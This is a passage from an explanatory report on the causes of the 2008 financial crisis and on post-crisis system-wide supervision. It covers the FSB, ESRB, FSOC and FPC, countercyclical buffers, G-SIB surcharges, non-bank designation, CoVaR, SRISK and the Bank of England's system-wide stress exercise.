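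More targeted tools existed, but authorities had hardly used them before the crisis. The de Larosière Group mentioned limiting the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value and changing tax rules that encouraged people to buy assets. It also recommended the Bank of Spain's practice of making banks build up reserves in good years to cover losses in bad ones. The IMF praised the Spanish rule but did not suggest it to Ireland or the United Kingdom, which faced similar booms. Even with the rule, Spain had a housing bubble and large financial firms failed there, which suggests limits to what the rule could achieve.

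The American commission rejected the idea that regulators had been powerless, concluding that they had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". It said the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup. Policymakers could have stopped the flood of bad mortgages into securities, and the Federal Reserve was the one body with the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending. The commission added that regulators could have asked for any authority they lacked.

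Some of the gaps were real, however. A 2000 law barred the federal and state governments from regulating derivatives that firms traded privately. The insurer American International Group (AIG) used these contracts to sell protection against losses on mortgage securities without having to set aside capital to cover them, and the government had to rescue it when it could not pay. Much lending had also moved to the shadow banking system, which did the work of banks without the same safeguards and had grown to rival the traditional banks in size. A large part of this system lay outside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between the firms a supervisor may examine and those it may not.

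Even supervisors with strong legal powers faced pressure not to use them. The American commission described the financial industry's heavy spending on lobbying and campaign contributions. Besley and Hennessy wrote that the general pressure in Britain was for lighter regulation. The de Larosière Group found that competition between financial centres made national supervisors reluctant to act alone, presumably because business could move to a country with looser rules.

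The IMF could only advise, and it needed a government's consent to examine a country's financial system in depth. The United States repeatedly refused such an examination between 2004 and 2007, though an examination might not have helped much. In a February 2006 review of the United Kingdom, IMF staff noted the banks' growing dependence on market borrowing and an increase in subprime lending, but still concluded that the British banking system was one of the strongest in the advanced economies.

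### Why did the warnings have so little effect?

In August 2005 the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil. He said that people who managed money had growing incentives to take risks, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown crisis. Something close to this happened two years later. Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere, and the IMF put the speech on its website, but the evaluators found that the speech had no influence on the IMF's work programme or its main reports. Most staff they asked thought colleagues had considered such a crisis improbable. Others suspected a turf war, because some people at the IMF had not wanted Rajan to take the lead on finance.

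Others besides Rajan had given warnings. Besley and Hennessy noted that the Bank for International Settlements, where Crockett and Borio had made the case for system-wide supervision, had repeatedly expressed concern, and that the Bank of England's stability reports had contained many warnings. The American commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. It listed signs that had been visible at the time, including the explosion in subprime lending, the unsustainable rise in house prices, the growth of mortgage debt and widespread reports of predatory lending. The Federal Reserve and other authorities had received warnings from many sources.

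In Europe, the de Larosière Group said that many people had commented on the growing imbalances, but that top policymakers did not agree on how serious they were or what to do about them. It added that "most early warnings were feeble anyway". Besley and Hennessy wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity.

The loudest warnings before 2008 were often about a different kind of crisis from the one that happened. The IMF repeatedly urged governments to deal with the large American trade deficit and the matching surpluses in countries such as China, because it feared that investors would suddenly abandon the dollar. When the crisis came, investors instead treated the dollar as a safe haven. The IMF was right that the imbalances were dangerous, but it had not connected them to the cheap credit that was encouraging large financial institutions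 to take more risk.

Its stability reports came closer to the real problem, but they described the risks in general terms, did not estimate their size, and offered repeated reassurance that the big banks were strong. They would have given a finance minister little reason to do anything unpopular.

The evaluators blamed much of this on groupthink. IMF economists generally believed that market discipline would keep large institutions out of serious trouble and that rich countries were unlikely to have such crises. Several senior staff said that a strongly dissenting view could "ruin one's career". Staff were also reluctant to challenge the American and British authorities, who had more data and large teams of well-qualified economists. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the IMF's managing director, called its failure to give an early and pointed warning a "humbling fact", according to Institutional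 Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem*.

Hindsight makes these warnings look better than they did at the time, since people also predict crises that never happen. An official in 2005 could not have acted on every gloomy speech. But an authority can be given a duty to answer serious warnings, which connects the explanation that warnings were ignored with the explanation that duties were missing. Turner proposed that the Bank of England could write formally to the FSA about risks to the system, and that the FSA would then have to say what it had done about them.

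### The case for blaming individual firms

Some of the failures were basic lapses within individual firms rather than problems of shared risk. The chief executive of Citigroup told the American commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Senior managers at AIG did not know the terms of the company's own derivatives contracts. Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn how many supposedly super-safe mortgage securities the firm held. Major institutions checked samples of the loans they were buying and found that a significant share did not meet their own standards, but still sold securities backed by those loans.

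The firms also had very little capital to absorb losses. The de Larosière Group reported that many had leverage above 30 to 1, and some as high as 60 to 1. At 60 to 1, a 1.7% fall in the value of a firm's assets wipes out its capital.

Weak rules allowed this. Capital requirements were especially light for securities that banks traded on their own account, and the banks' internal models had greatly underestimated the risks. Basel 1, an international capital standard, had even encouraged banks to move risks off their balance sheets. Its successor, Basel 2, took effect in the European Union only in January 2008, so the group thought it should not be named as a major cause of the crisis. But Basel 2 also required too little capital, partly because its designers shared the belief that securitisation had removed risk from the banks.

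According to the group, regulated institutions were the largest source of problems, which counts against putting too much blame on shadow banks and other business outside the regulatory perimeter. Supervisors had the right to inspect many of the firms that failed. US supervisors kept rating such firms as safe and sound, and often downgraded them just before they collapsed. Turner's account of the FSA helps explain how this could happen. Its staff had focused more on a firm's organisation and reporting procedures than on whether its business made sense. When they vetted senior managers, they looked more for past dishonesty than for technical skill.

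A good examiner could have found much of this by looking at one bank alone. This includes the mortgage risk that firms had moved from one part of their business to another, because it was still on their books.

The American commission disagreed about how much good stricter regulation would have done. Only six of its ten members signed the main report. Three others, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, argued in a separate dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, that the majority had paid too much attention to lax regulation in the United States. Housing bubbles had also appeared in Spain, Australia, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom, some of them larger than the American one. Big financial firms had failed in several European countries, in many cases under stricter regulation.

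Hennessey and colleagues' ten essential causes of the crisis include managers' decisions at many firms to take on large amounts of housing risk and fund it with too little capital and too much overnight borrowing. They list two system-wide causes separately. The first is the risk of contagion, which made governments afraid to let a large, interconnected firm fail. The second is a common shock, in which firms with no connection to each other had made similar bets on housing and failed at roughly the same time.

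Hennessey and colleagues' comparison with Europe is a good argument against explanations that depend on American politics or on one American agency. It is a weaker defence of firm-level regulation in general, because inadequate international standards could leave banks on both sides of the Atlantic short of capital. Hennessey and colleagues made this point themselves, and ranked those standards higher among the causes for that reason.

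The tenth commissioner, Peter Wallison, blamed too much government intervention (R Street, 2016). In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he complained that the majority had narrated the crisis without coherently explaining its cause. The majority found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies, had contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause, partly because their mortgage securities had essentially kept their value. Even if Wallison was right about why there were so many bad loans, that would not explain why so many banks held so little capital against them.

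No inquiry worked out how much of the damage each kind of failure caused, so Turner's ranking of the system-wide failure above the firm-level ones is a judgement. One way to test it is to imagine a very good supervisor of individual banks in 2006, who would have demanded more capital, questioned the overnight borrowing and stopped the sale of loans that failed the bank's own checks. Each bank would have lost less and been under less pressure to sell, so the system would have been safer too.

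The supervisor would still have had trouble judging how much capital was enough. Turner gave an example from the market for insurance against default by financial firms. Before the crash, prices in that market correctly indicated that Northern Rock was riskier than other banks, but their overall level suggested that risk across the sector was historically low. Investors had recognised that one bank was weaker than its peers but missed the weakness of the whole group, which was the mistake Crockett warned supervisors about.

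## Which bodies now watch the whole financial system, and what can they do?

Between 2009 and 2013 governments gave four bodies the job of watching the whole financial system: the international Financial Stability Board (FSB), the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). All of them can study almost anything in finance, but they differ widely in what they can make others do.

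### Four designs

| Body | Members | Duty | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, plus international organisations | Find weaknesses in the global system and coordinate the response | Persuasion and peer review |
| ESRB | Mostly EU central bank governors, with some EU officials and academics | Prevent or reduce systemic risk in the EU | Recommendations that the recipient must follow or explain |
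| US Council | The Treasury Secretary, heads of federal regulators and an insurance expert; state regulators have no vote | Identify risks and respond to threats to US financial stability | Placing a non-bank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision |
| FPC | Bank of England officials, the head of the conduct regulator and outside experts; the Treasury has no vote | Remove or reduce systemic risk in the UK | Binding directions to regulators on a short list of subjects |

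The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has the widest view of the financial system but the least authority over it. Its charter creates no legal obligations, so its standards take effect only when member countries write them into their own rules. It relies on peer pressure among governments to get them to do so.

The ESRB can warn of a danger or recommend a response. Whoever receives a recommendation must act on it or justify not acting, an arrangement known as "comply or explain". If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the member governments, but it cannot overrule the recipient. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about house prices and household debt. Nearly three years later it sent recommendations to six of them because the weaknesses were still there. The ESRB's membership may make it cautious, because a recommendation needs two-thirds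 of the votes cast and many of the voters run the institutions that the ESRB would be criticising.

Turner had proposed something similar for Britain, and Parliament went further. The FPC can make recommendations to anyone, and the two regulators that replaced the Financial Services Authority must follow them or explain why they haven't. It can also give those regulators binding directions on a few subjects, including leverage and the size of mortgages relative to incomes or home values. Parliament approves each subject in advance, presumably because a limit on mortgages affects who can buy a home. A direction cannot single out a named firm.

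The FPC's best-known measure was only a recommendation. In June 2014 it advised that no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages should be for 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. In July 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the share across all lenders stayed near that level. A regulator needs a view of the whole market to apply the 2025 limit, because no lender can tell from its own books how close the overall share is to 15%.

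The American Council brings together people who already run other agencies. The powers listed in the Federal Register (2026) include collecting information from regulators, pointing out gaps in regulation and publicly recommending stricter standards for a risky activity. The recommendations are not binding, but a regulator that rejects one must explain why in writing. To place a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision, the Council needs the votes of two-thirds of its serving voting members, including its chair, the Treasury Secretary, so a member of the president's cabinet can veto the use of its strongest power.

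### The countercyclical capital buffer

To counter booms, Borio proposed that banks build up capital in good years and run it down in bad ones. The countercyclical capital buffer is an attempt to do this, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how it should work.

A national authority first adds up all lending to households and businesses and divides it by the country's annual output (GDP). It then estimates the ratio's long-term trend. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between the ratio and the trend, in percentage points. Under the Basel rule the suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points, then rises evenly to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. Between those limits the formula is:

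buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

Suppose lending is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%. The gap is 6 points, halfway between 2 and 10, so the suggested buffer is 1.25%. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all of them loans in that country, would need an extra £2.5 billion of capital. If 40% of those assets were in a country with no buffer, the bank would need the weighted average of the two countries' rates, which is 0.75%, or £1.5 billion.

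The average depends on where the borrowers are, not where the bank is headquartered. Otherwise foreign banks could undercut domestic ones during a boom and the lending would continue. Authorities normally give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once. The Basel Committee wants banks to have enough capital to keep lending through a crisis, not just to survive it. It treats any restraint on the boom as a side benefit.

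The formula is only a starting point, because it can give badly wrong results. Suppose lending is 160% of GDP, exactly on trend, and then a recession shrinks GDP by 5%. The ratio jumps to about 168%, although lending has not grown. If the trend hardly moves, the formula gives a buffer of about 2%, just when banks should be free to use their capital. The estimated trend also responds slowly to turning points. The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities to consider other evidence too, such as asset prices, banks' funding costs and whether borrowers are keeping up with their payments, and to use their judgement.

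A boom may also be confined to one kind of loan, such as home loans. According to the BIS, a newer, narrower version of the buffer lets an authority raise requirements only against that kind of lending.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and past crises, but concedes that many of the criticisms have merit. European authorities have used their discretion freely when setting the buffer. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that they followed neither the Basel guide nor the variables that ESRB (2014) recommended.

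The drawback of discretion is that an authority that raises the buffer in a boom annoys banks and borrowers to prevent something that may never happen. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, most countries had set the buffer at zero and had nothing to release. The FPC had decided in December 2019 to aim for about 2% in ordinary times, partly to avoid this problem. The British rate was still only 1% on 11 March 2020, when the FPC cut it to zero.

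### The surcharge on the largest banks

The other main instrument addresses the spread of risk across firms by requiring extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most harm to the world economy. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains how supervisors score these banks.

The score gives a 20% weight to each of five categories: size, links to other financial firms, cross-border activity, complexity, and substitutability (how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services). Supervisors calculate these from thirteen indicators. For each indicator, they divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size.

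The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the totals and thresholds needed for a worked example. At the end of 2024, the banks in the sample had total exposures of €112.3 trillion, so an imaginary bank with €2.25 trillion would score 200 for size. The sample had €26.5 trillion of claims on other countries and €21.8 trillion of liabilities to them. If the imaginary bank had €1.06 trillion of these claims and €650 billion of these liabilities, it would score about 400 and 300, which average to 350 for cross-border activity. Suppose its other scores are as follows.

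| Category | Score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | 350 | 350 |
| Links to other financial firms | 250 | 250 |
| Substitutability | 700 | 500 (the cap) |
| Complexity | 300 | 300 |
| **Average** | | **320** |

The surcharge starts at a score of 130 and rises in steps, or "buckets", each 100 points wide. It is 1% of risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229, 1.5% from 230 to 329, and 2% from 330 to 429. The imaginary bank, with a score of 320, is in the second bucket. If it has €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra €12 billion of capital. If its complexity score rose from 300 to 350, its overall score, which is an average, would reach 330 and the surcharge would go up by €4 billion. So the bank has a reason to stay simple, at least when it is near a threshold.

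Without the cap, the same bank would have scored 360 and faced the higher surcharge from the start. The Basel Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability had a greater effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments and the safekeeping of securities. Supervisors can also override a score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence.

The FSB publishes the resulting list each November. The 2026 edition has 29 banks, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth bucket, which has a surcharge of 2.5%. BNP Paribas moved up to the third bucket, and the Japanese bank MUFG down to the first. The fifth bucket, at 3.5%, is empty and serves to deter further growth.

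By design, this system measures the harm that a bank's failure would cause, not how likely the failure is. That is close to what Crockett wanted when he argued for stricter targets for the banks that matter most. But it deals with only half of the problem he described, because none of the 13 indicators measures whether two banks own the same assets. And because each score is a share of a total, every bank in the sample could double its holdings of risky derivatives without any score changing.

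Banks can also lower their scores. Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks cut back some activities at the end of the year, when supervisors take most of the measurements, and that the banks with the most to gain cut back more.

The surcharge is now politically disputed in the United States. The Federal Reserve calculates it by both the international method and its own, and applies the higher result. Its own method uses fixed coefficients, so a bank's score can rise simply because the economy has grown. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed lowering some of these coefficients and adjusting them every year for growth and inflation. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* puts the resulting cut in surcharge capital at 10%, compared with 2.4% for a simple update.

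### Do the tools work?

The effect of these rules on lending is hard to measure because authorities tend to tighten them when credit is already growing fast. A simple comparison could therefore make a useful rule look useless or even harmful.

The Bank of Spain's rule on building up reserves began in 2000 and affected some banks more than others, which allowed an unusually good test of its effects. Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, used records of individual loans to compare how different banks treated the same firm, which separates a bank's willingness to lend from the firm's wish to borrow. In the crisis, each extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to firms by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

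The rule did less to restrain the boom. The banks it affected most lent less, but their customers could borrow from banks it affected less and from lenders it did not cover. The reserves were also too small for the losses that followed, and in 2012 the Spanish government had to borrow from its European partners to rescue several banks. The best single study therefore supports the Basel Committee's view that the buffer's main purpose is to protect lending in a bust, and that slowing a boom is a side benefit.

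Broader studies find some effect on credit growth. *The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven, 2017) covers 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 and finds that credit generally grew more slowly in those using such policies, especially credit to households. The association was weaker in rich countries with open financial systems. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam, Popescu and colleagues, 2020) pools more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. It finds a statistically significant effect on credit, which varied widely in size between tools, and a weaker and less certain effect on house prices. These studies don't directly show that the tools prevent crises, because crises are too rare for a good statistical test.

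Both studies also found signs that borrowing moves to lenders the rules do not cover, which is the main objection to these tools. The clearest measurement comes from Britain, where regulators had long set different capital requirements for different banks. Branches of foreign banks were exempt because they answered to supervisors in their home countries. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* that when requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

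On those figures, two-thirds of the effect remained. The leak could be larger today, since the study covered only one kind of competitor and other lenders have grown. The FSB reports that finance outside the banks grew twice as fast as banking in 2024, to $256.8 trillion, but this is weak evidence of a leak. The total includes pension funds and investment funds, which grow whenever share prices rise, and banks never did much of what these funds do.

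The rule that foreign banks must match a country's countercyclical buffer closes the gap that the British study found. It does not cover lenders that are not banks, so an authority needs some way to extend the regulatory perimeter to include them.

### The American power over firms that are not banks

In 2010, two years after the government had to rescue AIG, Congress gave the Council the power to "designate" a non-bank financial firm for supervision by the Federal Reserve, which also sets standards for the firm. The Council can do this if the firm's distress, or just the nature and scale of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability.

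In 2013 and 2014 the Council designated GE Capital and three insurers, AIG, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because the Council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into trouble or what designation would cost it. The Council released GE Capital that June because the company had shrunk enough. Under the first Trump administration the Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and it has not designated any firm since.

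The statute's test has stayed the same, but the Council has repeatedly changed its guidance on how to apply it. Under the December 2019 version, the Council would first look for risky activities across the system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would designate a firm only if that failed, and only after estimating the firm's likelihood of distress and weighing the costs of designation against the benefits. Under the Biden administration, FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped all of these conditions, which made designation easier.

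In March 2026, with new members, the Council voted unanimously to propose bringing most of them back. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) says the proposal generally reinstates the 2019 approach, and notes that the cost-benefit analysis and the estimate of likely distress are consistent with the MetLife ruling. The proposal would also raise the threshold for a threat from something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy, as in the 2023 approach, to something that could inflict "severe damage" on the economy. Under the proposal, as set out in the Federal Register, the Council would also consider whether regulation itself holds back growth and so endangers stability.

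There are reasonable arguments for starting with activities. Existing regulators usually know more about the firms and products they oversee, and designating one company can put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Starting with activities also suits common exposure better. If 200 small funds have made the same bet, designating the largest would achieve very little.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on other agencies to act. The proposal partly addresses this with a version of "comply or explain". The Council could notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask it to explain in writing, by a set date, what it would do in response. But the Council could not compel the regulator to act, and sometimes no regulator has the authority to, as with AIG's derivatives before 2008.

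The estimate of likely distress is harder to defend. In a boom, the firms that could do the most damage may look safe. That is one reason to judge a bank's importance only by the damage its failure would do, as regulators do when they set the international surcharge. The Council says it would assume a period of general financial stress and would not need to find that distress was likely. Even so, a firm that wanted to avoid designation would have one more estimate to dispute in court.

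The 2023 change had less effect than the argument over it might suggest. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a group of government inspectors general, found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. The Council explained that it had not selected any company for designation. Other committees had kept monitoring risks, and the auditors suggested changing the charter so that the designations committee would have to meet only when a company was under detailed review.

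Politicians in both parties want to restrain the Council's power to designate firms. On 9 February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill by Bill Foster, a Democrat, that would make the Council consider alternatives before designating a firm. Foster's office argues in *Rep. Foster’s Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House* (2026) that designation is slow and may delay a more immediate response. The bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 3682* (2026), went to the Senate's banking committee two days after the House passed it. If it became law, a future Council could not remove the requirement to consider alternatives simply by rewriting its guidance.

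The 2023 guidance remains in force until the Council adopts a replacement. The Council heard a summary of public comments at its meeting on 15 July 2026 and was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

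## How do supervisors measure a risk that no single bank can report?

Supervisors look for shared risk by combining many firms' records, studying how firms' share prices fall together, and asking many firms to work through the same bad scenario. These methods have improved a great deal since 2008, but each still leaves out part of the system.

### Combining firms' records

In *Going Forward* (2009), Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, then a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, said that a system-wide supervisor would need large firms to report figures that named their counterparties, meaning the firms on the other side of their deals. Supervisors could use these figures to draw an international "risk map" of who was exposed to whom. The data also had to cover hedge funds and other businesses that no supervisor examined. Before the crisis, he said, the supervisors of individual firms had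 not passed on enough information for anyone to assess these exposures.

Even identifying a counterparty could be difficult. Lehman Brothers consisted of nearly 3,000 legal entities, and the firms that dealt with them recorded their names in different ways. In 2012 the G20 leaders endorsed a global system of legal entity identifiers, 20-character codes that each belong to one company or fund. An entity's entry in the system can also name its parent. If one bank has lent £2 billion to a fund in London and another has lent £2 billion to a fund in the Cayman Islands, each bank sees only its own loan. The codes can show that both funds belong to the same group, which owes £4 billion. But holders have to renew their entries every year, and many let them lapse.

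In September 2009, the G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all privately traded derivatives to a trade repository, a central database of these contracts. Suppose ten banks each buy £5 billion of protection against mortgage losses from the same insurer. Each bank's books show one claim on a highly rated company, but the repository shows that the insurer could owe them £50 billion at once. AIG had built up a position of this kind before 2008.

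No single repository holds every trade. Firms report to different repositories under different national rules, and a supervisor can usually see only the trades that involve its own country's firms or markets. The two sides of a trade sometimes report different details, which makes it hard to match their reports and add up the exposures.

Private funds used to report very little. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which led to a confidential report called Form PF. Advisers to the larger private funds use it to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about their funds' borrowing and investments. A bank that lends to a hedge fund knows about its own loan, but the SEC can see how much the fund has borrowed in total.

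The information can arrive late. Under the original rules, the largest hedge fund advisers had 60 days after the end of each quarter to file, so the SEC might not learn until the end of May about a position a fund took in early January. A 2023 change required these advisers to report some events, including very large losses, within 72 hours. Confidentiality also limits who can use the data. The fund's lenders cannot see the form, and a foreign supervisor whose banks lend to the fund has no automatic right to it.

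The IMF and the FSB tried to fix such problems across countries with the Data Gaps Initiative, which began in 2009 with 20 recommendations to the G20. One result is a database at the BIS that supervisors of the largest banks use to confidentially share data on those banks' biggest exposures. It is probably the closest thing to Bini Smaghi's risk map, but it leaves out most of the financial system.

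National authorities can detect more of this risk by matching their own records. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) gives examples from its data on hedge funds, derivatives and repo, which is short-term borrowing secured on bonds. A hedge fund can increase its exposure to shares by borrowing to buy them or by using derivatives, so either set of records alone would understate its leverage. Combining the records showed that British banks were providing more of both types of leverage.

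The same data showed that hedge funds and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to hedge their future payments, have a common exposure. Both borrow heavily against medium-maturity gilts (British government bonds). If lenders became less willing to make such loans, both kinds of fund might have to sell at the same time. In other conditions, one might buy what the other sells, so the supervisor also needs to know what would make each sell.

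The Bank of England still cannot see who ultimately owns many gilts, and it has incomplete data on funds based abroad. It fills some of the gaps by talking to people in the market. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes part of a rise in French government bond yields to hedge funds reducing their leverage, and cites market intelligence as the evidence. Seventeen years after the G20 began this work, the FSB was still trying to find out how much its members could see of leveraged trading in government bonds.

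### Estimating shared risk from share prices

Share prices are public and change every day, so economists have used them to look for shared risk without waiting for firms to report. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, which is the whole system's value at risk (VaR) when one firm is in distress. At the 99% level, it is the figure that satisfies:

Pr(system's loss > CoVaR, given that the firm's loss equals its own VaR) = 1%

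ΔCoVaR, or "delta CoVaR", estimates how much a firm's distress matters to the financial system. It is the system's CoVaR when the firm is in distress minus the system's CoVaR when the firm is in its typical state.

Suppose the system's VaR is £20 billion and two banks each have a VaR of £1 billion. Bank A's losses have a correlation of 0.2 with the system's, and Bank B's have a correlation of 0.8. If losses follow a bell curve, ΔCoVaR is the correlation multiplied by the system's VaR, which gives £4 billion for Bank A and £16 billion for Bank B. The two banks would look identical to a supervisor who compared only their own VaRs.

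A high ΔCoVaR does not establish causation. Bank B's losses might spread to other banks, or Bank B might own the same property loans as they do. Rescuing it would help in the first case but do much less in the second.

Marginal expected shortfall (MES), developed by Viral Acharya and colleagues, measures how much each firm loses when the system is in trouble. It is the average fall in a firm's share price on the market's worst days, usually the worst 5%. Suppose the system consists of two banks, each with shares worth £100 billion, and on the system's worst days Bank A's shares fall by 2% on average and Bank B's by 6%. The system loses an average of £8 billion on those days, £6 billion of it from Bank B. A supervisor can therefore use MES to divide the total loss among firms.

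Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle's SRISK takes account of a firm's debt as well. It estimates how much capital the firm would lack in a crisis, such as a 40% fall in the stock market over six months:

SRISK = *k* × *D* − (1 − *k*) × (1 − *f*) × *E*

Here *D* is the firm's debt, *E* is the current market value of its shares, *f* is the fraction of that value it would lose in the crisis, and *k* is the share of its assets that it should fund with capital, often 8%. Suppose a bank has £920 billion of debt and £80 billion of shares, which would lose half their value in the crisis. It would then have £40 billion of capital and £960 billion of assets. It should have capital of 8% of £960 billion, or £76.8 billion, so its SRISK is the shortfall of £36.8 billion. Adding up the shortfalls of all firms gives an estimate for the system. A shortfall that many firms share is particularly dangerous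 because healthy firms may not be able to buy the weak ones.

The main weakness of all these measures is that they depend on market prices, which were calm before 2008. If investors become more optimistic and this bank's share price doubles, its SRISK drops to zero, even though its loans and debts have not changed.

Adrian and Brunnermeier tried to correct for this by forecasting ΔCoVaR from slower-moving warning signs, such as a firm's size, leverage and reliance on short-term borrowing. They calculated that a forecast from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR seen in the crisis. Acharya and colleagues found that firms with a higher MES in the year before the crisis tended to lose more during it. Like the insurance prices that Turner examined, share prices seem to have been a better guide to which banks were weaker than to whether the whole group was in danger.

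### The American stress test of 2009

Supervisors can use a stress test to look for a danger that investors have missed, because they choose the scenario. In February 2009 American regulators began testing the country's 19 largest banking groups, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. In the harsher of two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22% that year, and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. The banks estimated their losses and income over the two years, and supervisors checked each bank's estimates against the others'.

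The regulators published each bank's results on 7 May. They estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion in the harsher scenario. Ten of them needed a total of $185 billion of extra capital. They had already covered about $110 billion of that since the end of 2008, which left about $75 billion to raise. Nine of the ten had raised enough by November. The tenth, GMAC, which specialised in car loans, needed more government money.

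The Treasury had promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so regulators could publish bad news with less risk of starting a panic. They also told each weak bank to raise a specific amount of capital rather than reach a target ratio of capital to assets, because a bank can reach a ratio by cutting its lending, which would have deepened the recession.

Giving every bank the same scenario helped to show which risks they shared. When banks design their own tests, one may look at house prices and another at oil, so nobody learns how much a fall in house prices would hurt them all.

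But regulators had fixed the path of the economy in advance, so nothing the banks did could change it. A test of this kind leaves out the extra losses from fire sales and misses conflicts between banks' plans. If every bank intends to raise cash by selling the same bonds, each plan may look sensible on its own, but there may be too few buyers for all of them.

### Asking everyone at once

The Bank of England tried to measure risks that no single bank can report by running a system-wide exploratory scenario from June 2023 to November 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade in case one fails to pay. The Bank of England (2024) called it the first exercise of its kind in the world.

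The Bank gave firms a scenario of ten working days of market turmoil caused by geopolitical tensions. In it, gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra interest that companies paid on sterling bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. In the first round, each firm worked out how this would affect it and what it would do. The Bank compared the answers and added them up, including estimates for firms that had not taken part. In the second round, the Bank made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined reactions and asked the firms how they would change their plans.

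In the scenario, funds, insurers and pension schemes had to meet about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover actual or possible losses on a trade. Pension schemes and LDI funds, which had been at the centre of the 2022 gilt market crisis, faced most of these calls. They had built larger reserves since then, and they met most of the calls by handing over securities they already owned.

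Firms caused more trouble when they tried to rebuild those reserves. LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion, and many schemes had told their managers in advance to sell particular assets to meet such requests, whatever the price. The schemes, insurers, banks and other funds together wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of highly rated sterling company bonds. Banks, which normally buy such bonds and hold them until another buyer appears, were willing to take only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Prices would have had to fall quickly to attract other buyers.

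The exercise found a serious mismatch between fund managers' and banks' expectations about repo. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo borrowing as a way to meet urgent cash needs. The banks' answers suggested that over a third of these managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have refused extra repo. The banks had money to lend, but after the hedge fund's default they worried about which client might fail next.

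Both plans were reasonable. A cautious bank lends less when it cannot tell which clients are safe, and a fund that normally borrows against gilts expects to be able to do so again. The Bank of England could see that the plans conflicted because it had asked the banks and the funds about the same ten days.

Members of clearing houses also misjudged how much more initial margin, a deposit against possible future losses, they would have to provide. The median member's estimate of the increase was about nine times the clearing house's own figure. Many members had assumed that margin would rise as much as in past crises, but the clearing houses' models already included the turmoil of 2020 and 2022, so a similar shock raised it only slightly. This mistake made firms hold more cash than they needed, but the same method could leave them short in a different crisis.

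The gilt market coped, but only narrowly. Funds and pension schemes sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, which used up 70% of what banks would absorb before wanting better terms. Selling another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

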